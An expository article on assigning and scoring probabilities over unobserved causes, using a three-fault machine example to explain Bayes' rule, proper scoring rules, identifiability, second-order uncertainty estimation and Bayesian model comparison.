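# Probabilities over Explanations: How to Train and Score Models on Causes That Are Never Observed

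## Explanations, outcomes and the scoring problem

Holding a probability over explanations means judging how likely each of several possible causes is, given some evidence. Engineers do this when they consider which fault set off an alarm, and historians when they consider why a government fell. An ordinary forecast is about an outcome, meaning an event that people will observe and that can settle the forecast. An explanation, which statisticians also call a hypothesis, is a statement about what produced the evidence, and people may never observe whether it is true.

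In a probability model, an explanation usually appears as a latent variable, which one infers from the data and does not observe. Whether a variable is latent depends on the observer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), which studies how to train AI systems to report what they believe, gives a weather example. A system receives readings of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and a user asks it whether the sun was shining. Sunshine affects the readings, so they carry some information about it, but none of them measures it directly. A person who stood outside that day observed it directly.

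### A machine with three possible faults

Suppose a machine has exactly one of three faults, A, B or C. An engineer gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, based on her experience with similar machines. These are her priors, the probabilities she holds before she considers the evidence. The machine has an alarm, which sounds with probability 0.2 under fault A, 0.5 under fault B and 0.8 under fault C. Each of these is a likelihood, the probability of the evidence if a given explanation is true.

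Before anything happens she can already forecast the alarm, by averaging over the faults:

P(alarm) = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.16 = 0.41

Together with the remaining 0.59 for silence, this is her predictive distribution, the probabilities of the possible outcomes once she has averaged over everything she does not know. Then the alarm sounds. Bayes' rule turns the priors into posteriors, the probabilities of the faults after the evidence:

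P(fault | alarm) = P(fault) × P(alarm | fault) / P(alarm)

| Fault | Prior | Likelihood of the alarm | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.244 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.366 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.390 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.41 | 1 |

Fault C has gone from the least probable explanation to the most probable, though only narrowly, and its probability is still below one half. The posteriors also give a new predictive distribution. If the engineer resets the alarm, and trials are independent given the fault, the probability that it sounds again is 0.544.

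The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) describes the rule as particularly useful for inferring causes from effects, because people often know how frequently a cause produces an effect but rarely know the reverse. For example, a medical laboratory may know how often patients with a disease test positive, while a doctor wants to know how likely a patient who tested positive is to have the disease. The rule does not supply the priors. A second engineer who accepts the same likelihoods but starts from priors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 gets a posterior of 0.678 for fault C, even though both engineers calculate correctly.

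### How a score makes honesty the best policy

The engineer announces a probability r that the alarm will sound. Once the outcome is known, a scoring rule assigns a number to her forecast. Two rules are standard. The Brier score is (r − y)², where y is 1 if the alarm sounds and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability she gave to the actual outcome, which is −ln r if the alarm sounds and −ln(1 − r) if it does not. Both are penalties here, so lower is better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that the literature uses both this convention and the opposite one, in which forecasters try to maximize the score.

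If her real belief is 0.41, her expected Brier penalty for announcing r is

0.41 × (1 − r)² + 0.59 × r² = (r − 0.41)² + 0.2419

She cannot control the second term, which comes from the uncertainty of the alarm itself. The first term is zero only when she announces exactly what she believes. The logarithmic score is also lowest when she does this.

| Announced probability of an alarm | Expected Brier penalty | Expected logarithmic penalty |
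|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.410 | infinite |
| 0.2 | 0.286 | 0.792 |
| 0.41 (her belief) | 0.242 | 0.677 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| 0.8 | 0.394 | 1.041 |

A rule with this property for every possible belief is strictly proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if no other report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. Many sensible-looking rules are not strictly proper. For example, suppose the engineer's score is the probability she gave to what happened. An honest report would then score 0.41² + 0.59² = 0.516 on average, while reporting that the alarm will certainly stay silent would score 0.59. Gneiting and Raftery discuss this linear score as an appealing rule that is not proper.

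This worry is an old one in meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters could find it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to analyse the weather. His formula adds up the squared errors over all the classes the event might fall into, so it runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong class. (For a yes-or-no event, this is twice the version above.) Ten actual forecasts of rain scored 0.19. A forecaster who couldn't tell one day from another and gave the true rain frequency of 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42.

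Brier's sum also applies to three faults. After the alarm, the engineer expects a penalty of 0.654 if she reports her posteriors, 0.760 if she repeats her priors, and 1.22 if she declares fault C certain. So in principle a strictly proper rule can draw out her beliefs about the explanation just as it does her forecast of the alarm.

Two qualifications apply even when the outcome arrives on time. First, the argument applies to a forecaster who cares only about the expected score. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) points out that a rule that is proper for such a forecaster need not be proper for one who dislikes risk. Second, all strictly proper rules give the ideal report the best expected score, but Waghmare and Ziegel warn that they can rank two imperfect forecasters in different orders, however much data comes in.

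Statisticians and engineers also use these rules to train models. They adjust a model until its average penalty on the data is as low as possible, which is maximum likelihood when the score is logarithmic. Anything that stops a score from working therefore also stops much of ordinary training from working.

### When nobody opens the machine

The obstacle is that the score depends on the true value as well as the report, and someone has to supply that value. The alarm settled the forecast of 0.41, but it did not show whether the fault was C, to which the engineer gave a probability of 0.390. Her logarithmic penalty is 1.411 if the fault was A, 1.006 if it was B and 0.941 if it was C, and we can't tell which applies unless someone opens the machine. Averaging the three penalties with her own probabilities as weights doesn't solve the problem, because anyone who reported certainty in any fault,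 correct or not, would then get a penalty of zero, the best possible score.

Replacing the missing value with a judge's opinion changes what the score measures. Suppose a technician, who has not opened the machine either, writes down "C" whenever the alarm sounds. Reporting a probability of 1 for fault C now earns the lowest penalty. The rule is still strictly proper, but it elicits a forecast of the technician's verdict. Friedl and colleagues include this limit in their definition of the problem: developers cannot give feedback that depends directly on something they do not observe, and an evaluator can at most grade answers against a best guess.

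How much this matters depends on why the explanation is hidden. Some explanations are hidden only for a while. In the 1840s astronomers inferred an unseen planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. According to Friedl and colleagues, Neptune remained a latent variable until the night of 22 to 23 September 1846, when Johann Galle saw it through a telescope and corrected its calculated position by one degree. Anyone who had assigned a probability to the planet's existence a year earlier could have scored it that night. The explanation for a machine's behavior is also hidden only temporarily if a mechanic will take the machine apart next month. The usual scoring rules then apply with a delay, provided the mechanic does not open only the machines that look a certain way.

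Other explanations are known because they are part of a synthetic problem. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tests language models on maintenance problems much like the running example, in which a pump has exactly one of three faults (a worn bearing, a cracked impeller or a clogged intake) and the model reads an inspection log. A program draws the probabilities and generates the log from them, so the exact posterior can be calculated. Researchers can then compare the model's probability with the correct one, whereas opening a real pump would reveal only which fault it had. These answers hold for the simulated pumps and may not carry over to real ones.

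There are also explanations that no one will ever observe, such as whether a source meant to mislead or which of several pressures brought down a government. A confession or a newly opened archive provides more evidence, which has its own likelihood under each explanation, but it doesn't reveal the true answer directly. People sometimes confess falsely, and ministers' memoirs can be self-serving. New instruments sometimes make a question of this kind observable, as in the Neptune case, but until that happens a method that needs the true value cannot be used.

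### Why the cause matters when the forecast does not

We could give up on explanations and score only outcomes, which would be enough for many purposes but not when someone has to act on the cause.

Take two advisers who both accept the likelihoods of the running example. The first gives the faults A, B and C probabilities of 0.3, 0.7 and 0; the second gives them 0.65, 0 and 0.35. Both forecast an alarm with probability 0.41, and any scoring rule applied to that forecast will treat them alike. After the alarm the first adviser holds fault B to be 85% likely and wants to replace the part behind it. The second rules out B altogether, puts fault C at 68% and would spend the money there. At least one of the two is badly wrong, and the alarm forecast gives the owner no reason to prefer either. (Further outcomes might separate them, though what outcomes can reveal about beliefs of this kind has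 limits.)

Accurate forecasts can also lead to poor decisions in realistic data. One of Potash's test items describes 500 batteries from an older and a newer production line, which technicians charged either slowly or fast. Of the slowly charged batteries, 59.8% kept most of their capacity, compared with 32.1% of the others. Those figures are correct forecasts for a battery picked from either group. But the technicians had used slow charging mostly on batteries from the newer line, which last longer anyway. The item stipulates that the production line is the only common influence on charging speed and capacity. Weighting the two lines by their share of all 500 batteries then shows that 52.6% would keep most of their capacity if all were charged slowly, and 45.4% if all were charged fast. The benefit of slow charging is therefore about seven percentage points, far less than the 28 a manager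 would expect from the first pair of figures.

### Four questions about one number

An owner who receives the report "fault C, 0.39" may want to know several things about it, and the tests for them differ.

Given the priors and likelihoods, anyone can check by arithmetic whether the posterior was computed correctly, without opening the machine. In larger problems the sum over explanations is too long to carry out and one has to approximate it, but this is still a matter of calculation. Even a correct calculation can give a wrong answer if its inputs are wrong or incomplete. For example, if the machine has a fault D that nobody listed, the probabilities of A, B and C will still add up to 1.

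Probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies. Among all the machines for which the report was 0.39, about 39% should have fault C. Checking this requires finding out which fault each machine had. Brier compared 85 rain forecasts with what happened and found that the stated probabilities were related to the observed frequencies, but that the forecaster's scale needed adjusting. Calibration is also easier to achieve than it sounds. An engineer who ignores the alarm and always reports 0.2 for fault C is perfectly calibrated over all machines if her priors are right, but her reports don't help diagnose a machine whose alarm has sounded.

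A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability. The simplest requirement is that the probabilities of rival possibilities are never negative and sum to 1, which the encyclopedia entry *Bayesian Epistemology* presents as the first norm for degrees of belief. The laws also require the forecast to match the one implied by the priors and likelihoods. If the engineer's priors and likelihoods imply a probability of 0.41 for the alarm but she gives it 0.55, her probabilities are incoherent, and we can detect this without knowing the true fault. But coherence guarantees little about accuracy. The engineer who starts from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 is as coherent as her colleague, and so are both advisers. Potash therefore measures coherence and accuracy separately.

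A reported probability can be correct, calibrated and coherent without being what the model believes. Friedl and colleagues distinguish truthfulness, saying what is so, from honesty, saying what one takes to be most probable. In their example, a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When he repeats a mistaken call of theirs, he is honest but wrong. A second referee, who overrules a correct call because he falsely suspects his linesmen of taking bribes, is also honest but wrong. For a model that reports probabilities, the corresponding question is whether the 0.39 it prints matches the probability it represents internally. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which develops the Scientist AI proposal, uses "honest" differently, for answers that depend only on the prior, the class of models and the data,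 and not on what the answer will bring about. An honest posterior in this sense can still be mistaken, for instance because there were too few data or the prior was bad.

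## What outcomes can reveal about beliefs in explanations

The two advisers in the running example disagreed about the faults but agreed about the alarm, so no score on the alarm could distinguish them. An exact condition on how the explanations' predictions relate to one another determines whether we can infer the belief behind a forecast.

### When a forecast determines a belief

The likelihoods form a table L, with a row for each outcome and a column for each explanation, and the forecaster's probabilities for the explanations form a list b.

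| Outcome | Fault A | Fault B | Fault C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Silence | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Her forecast is the product Lb. For each row of L, she multiplies every entry by the probability of its fault and adds the results. With b = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), this gives 0.41 for the alarm and 0.59 for silence. Under a strictly proper score, she minimizes her expected penalty by announcing Lb. The score can't reveal anything more about b, because her expected penalty depends on b only through Lb. An owner who knows L can recover b from the forecast only if no other belief gives the same forecast.

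The forecast Lb determines the belief b, whatever b is, exactly when the columns of L are linearly independent, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others (the weights may be negative). Two beliefs b and b′ give the same forecast when L(b − b′) = 0, and if the columns are independent, this happens only when b = b′. If the columns are dependent, Ld = 0 for some list of numbers d that are not all zero. The entries of d sum to zero because every column of L sums to 1. The forecaster can therefore add a small multiple of d to any belief that gives every explanation a positive probability and get a different belief with the same forecast. Statisticians then say that b is not identifiable.

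The alarm table has two rows and three columns, so its columns must be linearly dependent. Fault B's column is the average of the other two, so moving probability from B to A and C in equal parts leaves the forecast unchanged. This is why (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) both give 0.41. The two advisers' beliefs, (0.3, 0.7, 0) and (0.65, 0, 0.35), are the endpoints of the line segment of beliefs that give this forecast. Only the extreme forecasts identify a single belief, with 0.2 implying certainty in fault A and 0.8 implying certainty in fault C.

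If everyone agreed that fault B was impossible, the forecast for one alarm would be enough to work out the probability of fault C. That probability would be (forecast − 0.2) / 0.6, so a forecast of 0.41 would imply a probability of 0.35.

### Adding outcomes

Suppose the engineer forecasts two trials of the machine instead of one, and the trials are independent given the fault.

| Two trials | Fault A | Fault B | Fault C | Forecast from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | Forecast from (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) |
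|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both alarm | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.223 | 0.205 |
| Exactly one alarm | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.374 | 0.410 |
| No alarm | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.403 | 0.385 |

The three columns are now independent, so the forecast determines the belief. The forecasters also differ in what they expect after one alarm. The first forecaster gives another alarm a probability of 0.544, and the second gives it 0.5. With n such trials, we can separate up to n + 1 explanations if their alarm probabilities all differ.

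In practice, outcomes can separate the two beliefs only weakly. If the engineer holds the first belief but announces 0.205 for two alarms, her expected Brier penalty on that event rises by only (0.223 − 0.205)², or about 0.0003. Small errors in the forecasts also grow when the owner uses them to infer beliefs about the faults. With the single-alarm forecast fixed at 0.41, an error of 0.01 in the two-alarm forecast moves the inferred probability of fault B by 0.11. A different kind of outcome may separate the beliefs much better than a repeat of the old one. Suppose the machine also has a warning light that comes on with probability 0.9 under fault B and 0.1 under the other two. The two forecasters would then give probabilities of 0.34 and 0.50 that the light comes on.

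Inferring the forecaster's belief also depends on the trials being independent. Suppose the sensor sticks with probability 0.09, which makes the second trial copy the first. A forecaster who believes (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) and knows about the sticking gives two alarms a probability of about 0.223. An owner who doesn't know about it will wrongly conclude that she holds the other belief.

### Explanations that predict the same thing

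Extra trials don't help when two explanations make identical predictions about every outcome. Suppose fault C can arise from a manufacturing flaw or from wear, and the machine behaves identically in both cases. The table's columns for these two causes are then equal, however many rows it has. The forecast depends only on the sum of the two causes' probabilities, so the forecaster can divide that sum between them in any way without changing her score.

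*Discretion in the Loop* (2025) asks whether college advisors who work with an algorithm show expertise in choosing which students to help. The available data record the algorithm's inputs for each student, what the advisor did and how the student fared. The paper proves that causal models with and without advisor expertise can produce exactly the same statistics in such data. It also finds that expertly targeted help requires the advisors' actions and the later outcomes to be related even among students with the same inputs, which the data can test. If this relation is missing, the data count against expertise of that kind, but finding it doesn't establish that the advisors have expertise. An experiment might do more, because explanations that predict the same passive observations can predict different outcomes when help is assigned at random.

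### Beliefs about probabilities

A forecaster who is certain that a coin is fair gives heads a probability of 0.5, and so does one who is certain that the coin is either two-headed or two-tailed and thinks the two equally likely. One toss can't distinguish these beliefs because, as before, the fair coin's column is the average of the other two. With two tosses, the first forecaster gives two heads a probability of 0.25 and the second gives it 0.5. They differ even more on one head and one tail, to which the first gives 0.5 and the second gives 0.

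Machine learning researchers call the first forecaster's uncertainty aleatoric, because it comes from chance in the process, and the second's epistemic, because it comes from a lack of knowledge. They describe both beliefs as second-order distributions, which are probability distributions over probabilities. The engineer also has one, because she thinks the alarm rate is 0.2 with probability 0.5, 0.5 with probability 0.3, and 0.8 with probability 0.2. Any belief over explanations implies a second-order distribution if each explanation assigns probabilities to the outcomes.

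Several research groups have tried to train networks to report such distributions directly, using ordinary data with one observed label per case. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) examines the losses proposed for this training. It sets two modest requirements: the reported uncertainty should shrink on average as data accumulate, and with unlimited data the report should settle on the true probability.

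The simplest of these losses averages an ordinary penalty, such as the Brier score, over the reported distribution. In the running example, an engineer who reports her beliefs honestly would expect a penalty of 0.297. If she instead claimed to be certain of fault B, which she thinks is only 30% likely, she would expect 0.25. If she could name any alarm rate, she would do best by claiming to be certain that it is exactly 0.41, with an expected penalty of 0.242. Bengs and colleagues prove that the best report always claims complete certainty, even after only a handful of observations, if the average penalty is never smaller than the penalty of the average forecast. Both the Brier and the logarithmic score meet this condition.

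Other proposals add a penalty, weighted by λ, for moving away from a uniform distribution. The paper proves two results for losses that apply this penalty to every training example. If λ is too small, the learner still reports certainty from the start, and if λ is too large, the learner never becomes certain. The bounds may leave a gap between them, so the theorems don't rule out every λ.

The paper's simulations measure the report's uncertainty by its entropy, on a scale where 0 is certainty and 9.97 is complete ignorance. For a fair coin with λ = 10, the entropy fell from 9.96 after 10 tosses to 4.87 after 100,000. With λ = 0.1, it fell from 7.38 to 1.58. These declines are hard to reconcile with the paper's argument that a penalty on every example does not fade as the sample grows. The published values match a calculation that applies the penalty once to the whole sample, as Bayesian updating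 does with a prior. The simulations therefore support a narrower criticism, that whoever chooses λ also decides how uncertain the learner will look.

### Why one outcome is not enough

That left open whether a better loss was possible. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) considered losses in general. The core of the problem follows from the paper's definition and three premises.

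The first premise is that the loss compares the reported distribution R with a single outcome y. The second is that the forecaster wants the lowest expected loss according to her own belief. Her expected loss is then

Σ m(y) × loss(R, y), summed over the outcomes y,

where m(y) is the average probability her belief gives to y. Nothing else about her belief enters the formula. The third premise is that she may hold any second-order belief at all, so that many different beliefs share the same average. The two coin forecasters share one, and they expect the same loss from every possible report. If "certainly fair" is the uniquely best report for the forecaster who believes it, it is also the uniquely best report for the one who is sure that the coin is not fair. So no loss of this form can be strictly proper.

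Bengs and colleagues claim a stronger result in their theorem, that two large classes of loss are not even proper. The first class contains losses that penalize concentrated reports. For a yes-or-no outcome, the theorem's conditions mean that some report does worse than another whatever happens, so a forecaster who believes the worse report has no reason to give it. The second class contains continuous losses that are lower exactly when the report's average gives more probability to what happened. The theorem is too strong for this class, because the Brier score of the average forecast meets its conditions for a yes-or-no outcome and is proper, since no report does better in expectation than an honest one. This score isn't strictly proper, because every report with the same average does equally well. Bengs and colleagues say that their results do not completely exclude a suitable loss. The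 simpler argument above does exclude a strictly proper one, as long as its three premises hold.

The impossibility result depends on the third premise. If everyone agrees that only faults A and C are possible, each average alarm rate corresponds to only one belief, so a single alarm is enough to reveal that belief. The result therefore applies the identifiability condition to a table with two rows and a column for every conceivable alarm rate.

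Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning second-order beliefs must be Bayesian and start from a prior. They argue that scoring a second-order report directly would require observing probabilities themselves, and that such data cannot exist because the true probability in a given case is a constant. Jessica (2024) argues in a statistics blog post, *Calibration “resolves” epistemic uncertainty*, that reporting second-order beliefs is therefore hard to justify if the only goal is to minimize prediction loss. She still thinks they are useful for communicating what one believes and for finding out what went wrong when a model fails.

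Proper scores can also measure the uncertainty in a second-order distribution that someone has already obtained. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) splits the expected loss into a part that no learner can remove and a part that comes from imperfect knowledge. With the Brier score, the engineer's total of 0.242 consists of 0.187 from chance and 0.055 from not knowing the fault. For the belief (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), the total is the same, but the parts are 0.205 and 0.037. The calculation takes the belief as given and creates no incentive to report it honestly.

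### Predicting two outcomes at once

The most direct way around the impossibility is to drop the first premise and observe more than one outcome per case. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) trains a model on pairs of independent responses to the same input, such as the labels that two people give to one picture. The model predicts the first response, then is given that response and predicts the second. Seeing the first response doesn't help a model that already gives the true probabilities for that input, but it should change the forecast of a model that doesn't. The paper compares using the first response to a student copying a neighbor's answer, which an expert doesn't need to do.

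The size of the change measures the model's uncertainty about the true probability. If p is the model's probability for a response and q is its probability for the same response after seeing it once, the variance of the true probability around p is p × (q − p). For the engineer this is 0.41 × (0.544 − 0.41) = 0.055, the part of her uncertainty that comes from not knowing the fault. The variance is 0 for the forecaster who is certain the coin is fair and 0.25 for the one who expects two heads or two tails.

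Johnson and colleagues prove that a model with calibrated forecasts of pairs also gives the correct variance, on average over the inputs that it does not distinguish. They assume nothing about the form of the true probabilities. It follows that among cases with an estimated variance of at most 0.001, at least 95% have a true probability within 0.14 of the forecast. At the engineer's variance of 0.055, the same bound exceeds 1 and so rules out no true probability.

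The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each labeled by more than 50 people. The target was the share of annotators who chose each label, so they could check each model's estimate of its own squared error against the actual error. In a harder version, they added extra classes and scrambled the middle of each picture.

| Method | Estimated error | Actual error | Estimated error, harder version | Actual error, harder version |
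|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Pair prediction (best version) | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble measures uncertainty by the disagreement among its networks, and its estimate did not change when its actual error almost tripled. Evidential deep learning uses a loss of the kind that Bengs and colleagues criticized. The best pair model gave better estimates without losing accuracy: it matched the ensemble, with 94.9% of the original labels correct.

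In a second test, a small language model learned to make true statements about the digits of π. Comparing p with q helped to identify its false statements, even though the model had seen none in training. The fraction of false statements mostly stayed within the theoretical bound. But for some samples the ratio p/q exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and in rare cases it reached 10,000 or more. The guarantee depends on calibration over pairs of whole sentences, which is hard to achieve.

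### Several labels per case

A pair of labels gives the mean and variance of a second-order distribution but not its full shape. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to any number of labels. Its example is a model that gives a 50% probability that a patient's bone needs a cast. The X-rays with this forecast may all be ambiguous, or half may show a bone that clearly needs a cast and half a bone that clearly doesn't. One doctor's opinion per X-ray can't distinguish these cases, because both produce an even split. If two doctors judge each X-ray independently, they disagree half the time on the ambiguous X-rays and never on the clear ones.

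A model is higher-order calibrated if the second-order distribution it reports matches the spread of true probabilities among the cases that receive that report. We can't check this directly, but we can check the distribution of k labels per case. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no labels, a model calibrated for k labels accurately estimates the first k moments of the spread (the averages of the true probability, its square, its cube and so on). This fits the machine example, where three known alarm rates required two moments. Two labels per case are enough to divide Brier-type uncertainty into its two parts. Estimating the full shape of the spread takes many more labels, because the remaining error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√k. For yes-or-no labels, the bound on that error is 0.1 at k = 100.

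The number of cases needed grows quickly with the number of classes and labels per case. According to the paper's bound, reaching an error of 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 1,000 cases when there are two classes and two labels per case. With ten classes it takes about 8,200, and with ten classes and ten labels per case about 12.8 million. These figures apply to each group of cases that receive the same forecast. Because the bound is a worst-case guarantee, far fewer cases may be enough in practice.

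The experiment also used CIFAR-10H. The researchers trained an image classifier on 45,000 photographs with one label each and sorted its forecasts into 100 groups. They then used half of the relabeled pictures to learn the spread of annotators' opinions in each group. On the other half, the estimates of aleatoric uncertainty improved with more labels per picture, with a clear gain beyond two. The pictures with the largest share of epistemic uncertainty mostly showed objects that were closely cropped or seen from odd angles but that people recognized easily. Those with the largest share of aleatoric uncertainty were mainly poor or ambiguous images that annotators disagreed about.

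Repeated labels aren't available for many questions about explanations. Ahdritz and colleagues mention health outcomes, which happen once per patient, and a given government falls only once. Where several experts can give opinions, the opinions must also be independent given the case. Two doctors who learned the same mistaken rule will agree too often, and the method will treat their agreement as evidence that the cases are clear-cut, much as the owner misread the sticking sensor. Even a perfect result describes only how opinions or outcomes vary, so finding a probability for fault C also requires knowing how likely each outcome is under each fault.

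### When the forecaster also chooses the likelihoods

So far the owner and the engineer have agreed on L. If they disagree without knowing it, the owner will misread an honest forecast. Suppose both rule out fault B, but the engineer thinks fault C sets off the alarm with probability 0.62 and the owner thinks the probability is 0.8. If the engineer thinks fault C is 50% likely, she forecasts 0.41. The owner works backwards from that forecast using his own L and concludes that she thinks fault C is 35% likely.

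The problem is worse if the forecaster may supply L herself, because outcomes then test only the product of L and b. Even two trials no longer determine her belief. Suppose she claims that there are only two faults, equally likely, with alarm probabilities of 0.176 and 0.644. Her forecasts for one alarm and for two in a row will match the engineer's. Their forecasts for three in a row will differ only slightly, with hers at 0.136 and the engineer's at 0.144.

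With enough trials, the outcomes can determine the set of alarm rates and the weight of each. For three faults with unknown and different rates, five trials per machine are enough, since there are three rates and two free weights to determine. But the outcomes can't show which fault has which rate. A forecaster can swap faults A and C, giving faults A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and alarm rates of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Her forecasts for any series of alarms will be identical to the engineer's. But after one alarm she puts fault C at 0.244 instead of 0.390 and fault A at 0.390 instead of 0.244, so she would have the owner replace the wrong part. Her scores on alarms will still always equal the engineer's, even when whole models are compared by how well they predicted the evidence.

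Something other than the forecasts must therefore tie each explanation to its predictions. Agreeing that fault C sets off the alarm more often than fault A would be enough to rule out the exchange. The same requirement applies when correcting a score that uses a noisy stand-in for the truth, where the table contains the stand-in's error rates. An engineer can measure L by installing each fault in a test machine and counting the alarms. This requires her to know the fault in each test machine, but not in the machine she is diagnosing.

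## Comparing explanations by how well they predicted the evidence

Once the engineer has tied each fault to definite predictions, she can score the faults against outcomes. If what happened was more probable under one fault than another, the first fault becomes more probable relative to the second. Statisticians call this Bayesian model comparison. She doesn't need to learn which explanation is true, but the result depends on what each explanation assumes and which explanations she has listed.

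### Bayes factors and marginal likelihoods

To compare faults C and A after the alarm, we divide Bayes' rule for one by Bayes' rule for the other. The overall probability of the alarm cancels, which leaves

P(C | alarm) / P(A | alarm) = [P(C) / P(A)] × [P(alarm | C) / P(alarm | A)] = 0.4 × 4 = 1.6

The left side is the posterior odds. On the right, 0.4 is the prior odds and 4 is the Bayes factor. An engineer with different priors would get different posterior odds, but the alarm would still multiply her odds by 4, and silence would divide them by 4.

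So far each fault has had a known alarm rate, but most explanations leave something open. Suppose fault C is a worn sensor, and half of all worn sensors sound the alarm with probability 0.7 and the other half with probability 0.9. The probability of one alarm is still 0.8. The probability of two alarms is the average of 0.49 and 0.81, which is 0.65 and not 0.64. This average is the marginal likelihood of two alarms under fault C. If the unknown quantity θ can take any value in a range, the average becomes an integral:

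p(evidence | explanation) = ∫ p(evidence | θ) × p(θ) dθ

Here p(θ) is a second prior, which gives the probability of each value of θ if the explanation is true. In general, the Bayes factor is the ratio of two marginal likelihoods.

This averaging automatically penalizes flexible explanations. Suppose a coin is either fair or has an unknown bias, with every probability of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely. Under the unknown-bias explanation, averaging gives each possible number of heads in 100 tosses the same probability, 1/101.

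| Heads in 100 tosses | Probability if fair | Probability if the bias is unknown | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0796 | 0.0099 | 8.0 for the fair coin |
| 60 | 0.0108 | 0.0099 | 1.1 for the fair coin |
| 70 | 0.00002 | 0.0099 | 427 for the unknown bias |

The unknown-bias explanation can fit any result, but its probabilities must sum to 1, so each result gets only a small probability. The fair-coin explanation puts most of its probability on results near 50, so it scores higher than the unknown-bias explanation when one of them occurs and lower when the result is far from 50.

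### Scoring an explanation one prediction at a time

A marginal likelihood looks like a single judgment on all the evidence at once, but it is also a running total of forecasts. By the product rule of probability, for any series of outcomes y₁ to yₙ,

p(y₁, …, yₙ) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log p(y₁, …, yₙ) = Σ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

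Each term on the right is the logarithmic score of a forecast of the next outcome, based on the outcomes before it. For the coin of unknown bias, the forecast probability of heads after h heads in k tosses is (h + 1)/(k + 2). Suppose the first three tosses are heads, heads and tails.

| Toss | Forecast of the actual result, unknown bias | Penalty | Forecast, fair coin | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
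| Heads | 1/2 | 0.693 | 1/2 | 0.693 |
| Heads | 2/3 | 0.405 | 1/2 | 0.693 |
| Tails | 1/4 | 1.386 | 1/2 | 0.693 |
| Total | 1/12 | 2.485 | 1/8 | 2.079 |

The penalties differ by 0.405, the logarithm of the Bayes factor of 1.5 in favor of the fair coin. Reordering the same tosses would change the individual forecasts but not the total penalty. Over 100 tosses with 60 heads, the total penalties are 69.3 for the fair coin and 69.4 for the unknown bias.

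Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, trace this reading to the statistician Philip Dawid, who in 1984 called such step-by-step scoring "prequential", short for predictive sequential. They add a second reading based on cross-validation, the usual test in machine learning, which hides part of the data, trains a model on the rest and scores its predictions of the hidden part. They prove that the log marginal likelihood equals the sum of the average cross-validation scores for every possible size of hidden part, from one data point to all of them. They also prove that, among scores built from a model's loss in this way, only the logarithmic one gives a total that doesn't depend on the order of the data.

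The identity partly solves the problem that the true cause is never observed, because we can compare any two explanations that make forecasts about the same observable outcomes by how accurate those forecasts were.

However, this score evaluates the explanation, so it doesn't give the person reporting on it a reason to be honest. Suppose the engineer wants to blame fault C after the alarm and reports probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The marginal likelihoods of the three faults remain 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 whatever she reports. An owner who knows her priors can recalculate the probabilities and detect the false report. But if she may state her priors afterwards, she can claim that they were 0.294, 0.118 and 0.588, which would produce exactly the probabilities she reported. The owner can require her to commit to her priors before the trial and score the probability of an alarm that they imply.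 Those false priors imply 0.588 instead of the 0.41 implied by her real priors, so stating them would worsen her expected score, but other false priors that also imply 0.41 would not.

### The prior inside the explanation

The result for 60 heads depended on what "unknown bias" meant. Suppose the rival explanation is instead that the coin favors heads moderately, with every bias from 0.5 to 0.7 equally likely. This explanation gives no probability to biases such as 0.2 or 0.9, which predict 60 heads poorly, so its marginal likelihood rises from 0.0099 to about 0.048. The same 60 heads now favor the rival explanation by about 4.4 to 1, whereas before they favored the fair coin by 1.1 to 1. If the two explanations start at even odds, the probability that the coin is fair is 0.52 in the first comparison and 0.19 in the second.

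Both versions of the rival estimate the bias at about 0.60 after the tosses. With enough data, priors have little effect on the estimate of a quantity inside an explanation, but they can still decide which explanation wins. In the coin example, no prior over biases can make the rival beat the fair coin by more than 7.5 to 1, which is the ratio for a bias of exactly 0.6, the value that best fits 60 heads. An analyst who is unsure of the prior could report that limit together with the Bayes factors from several reasonable priors.

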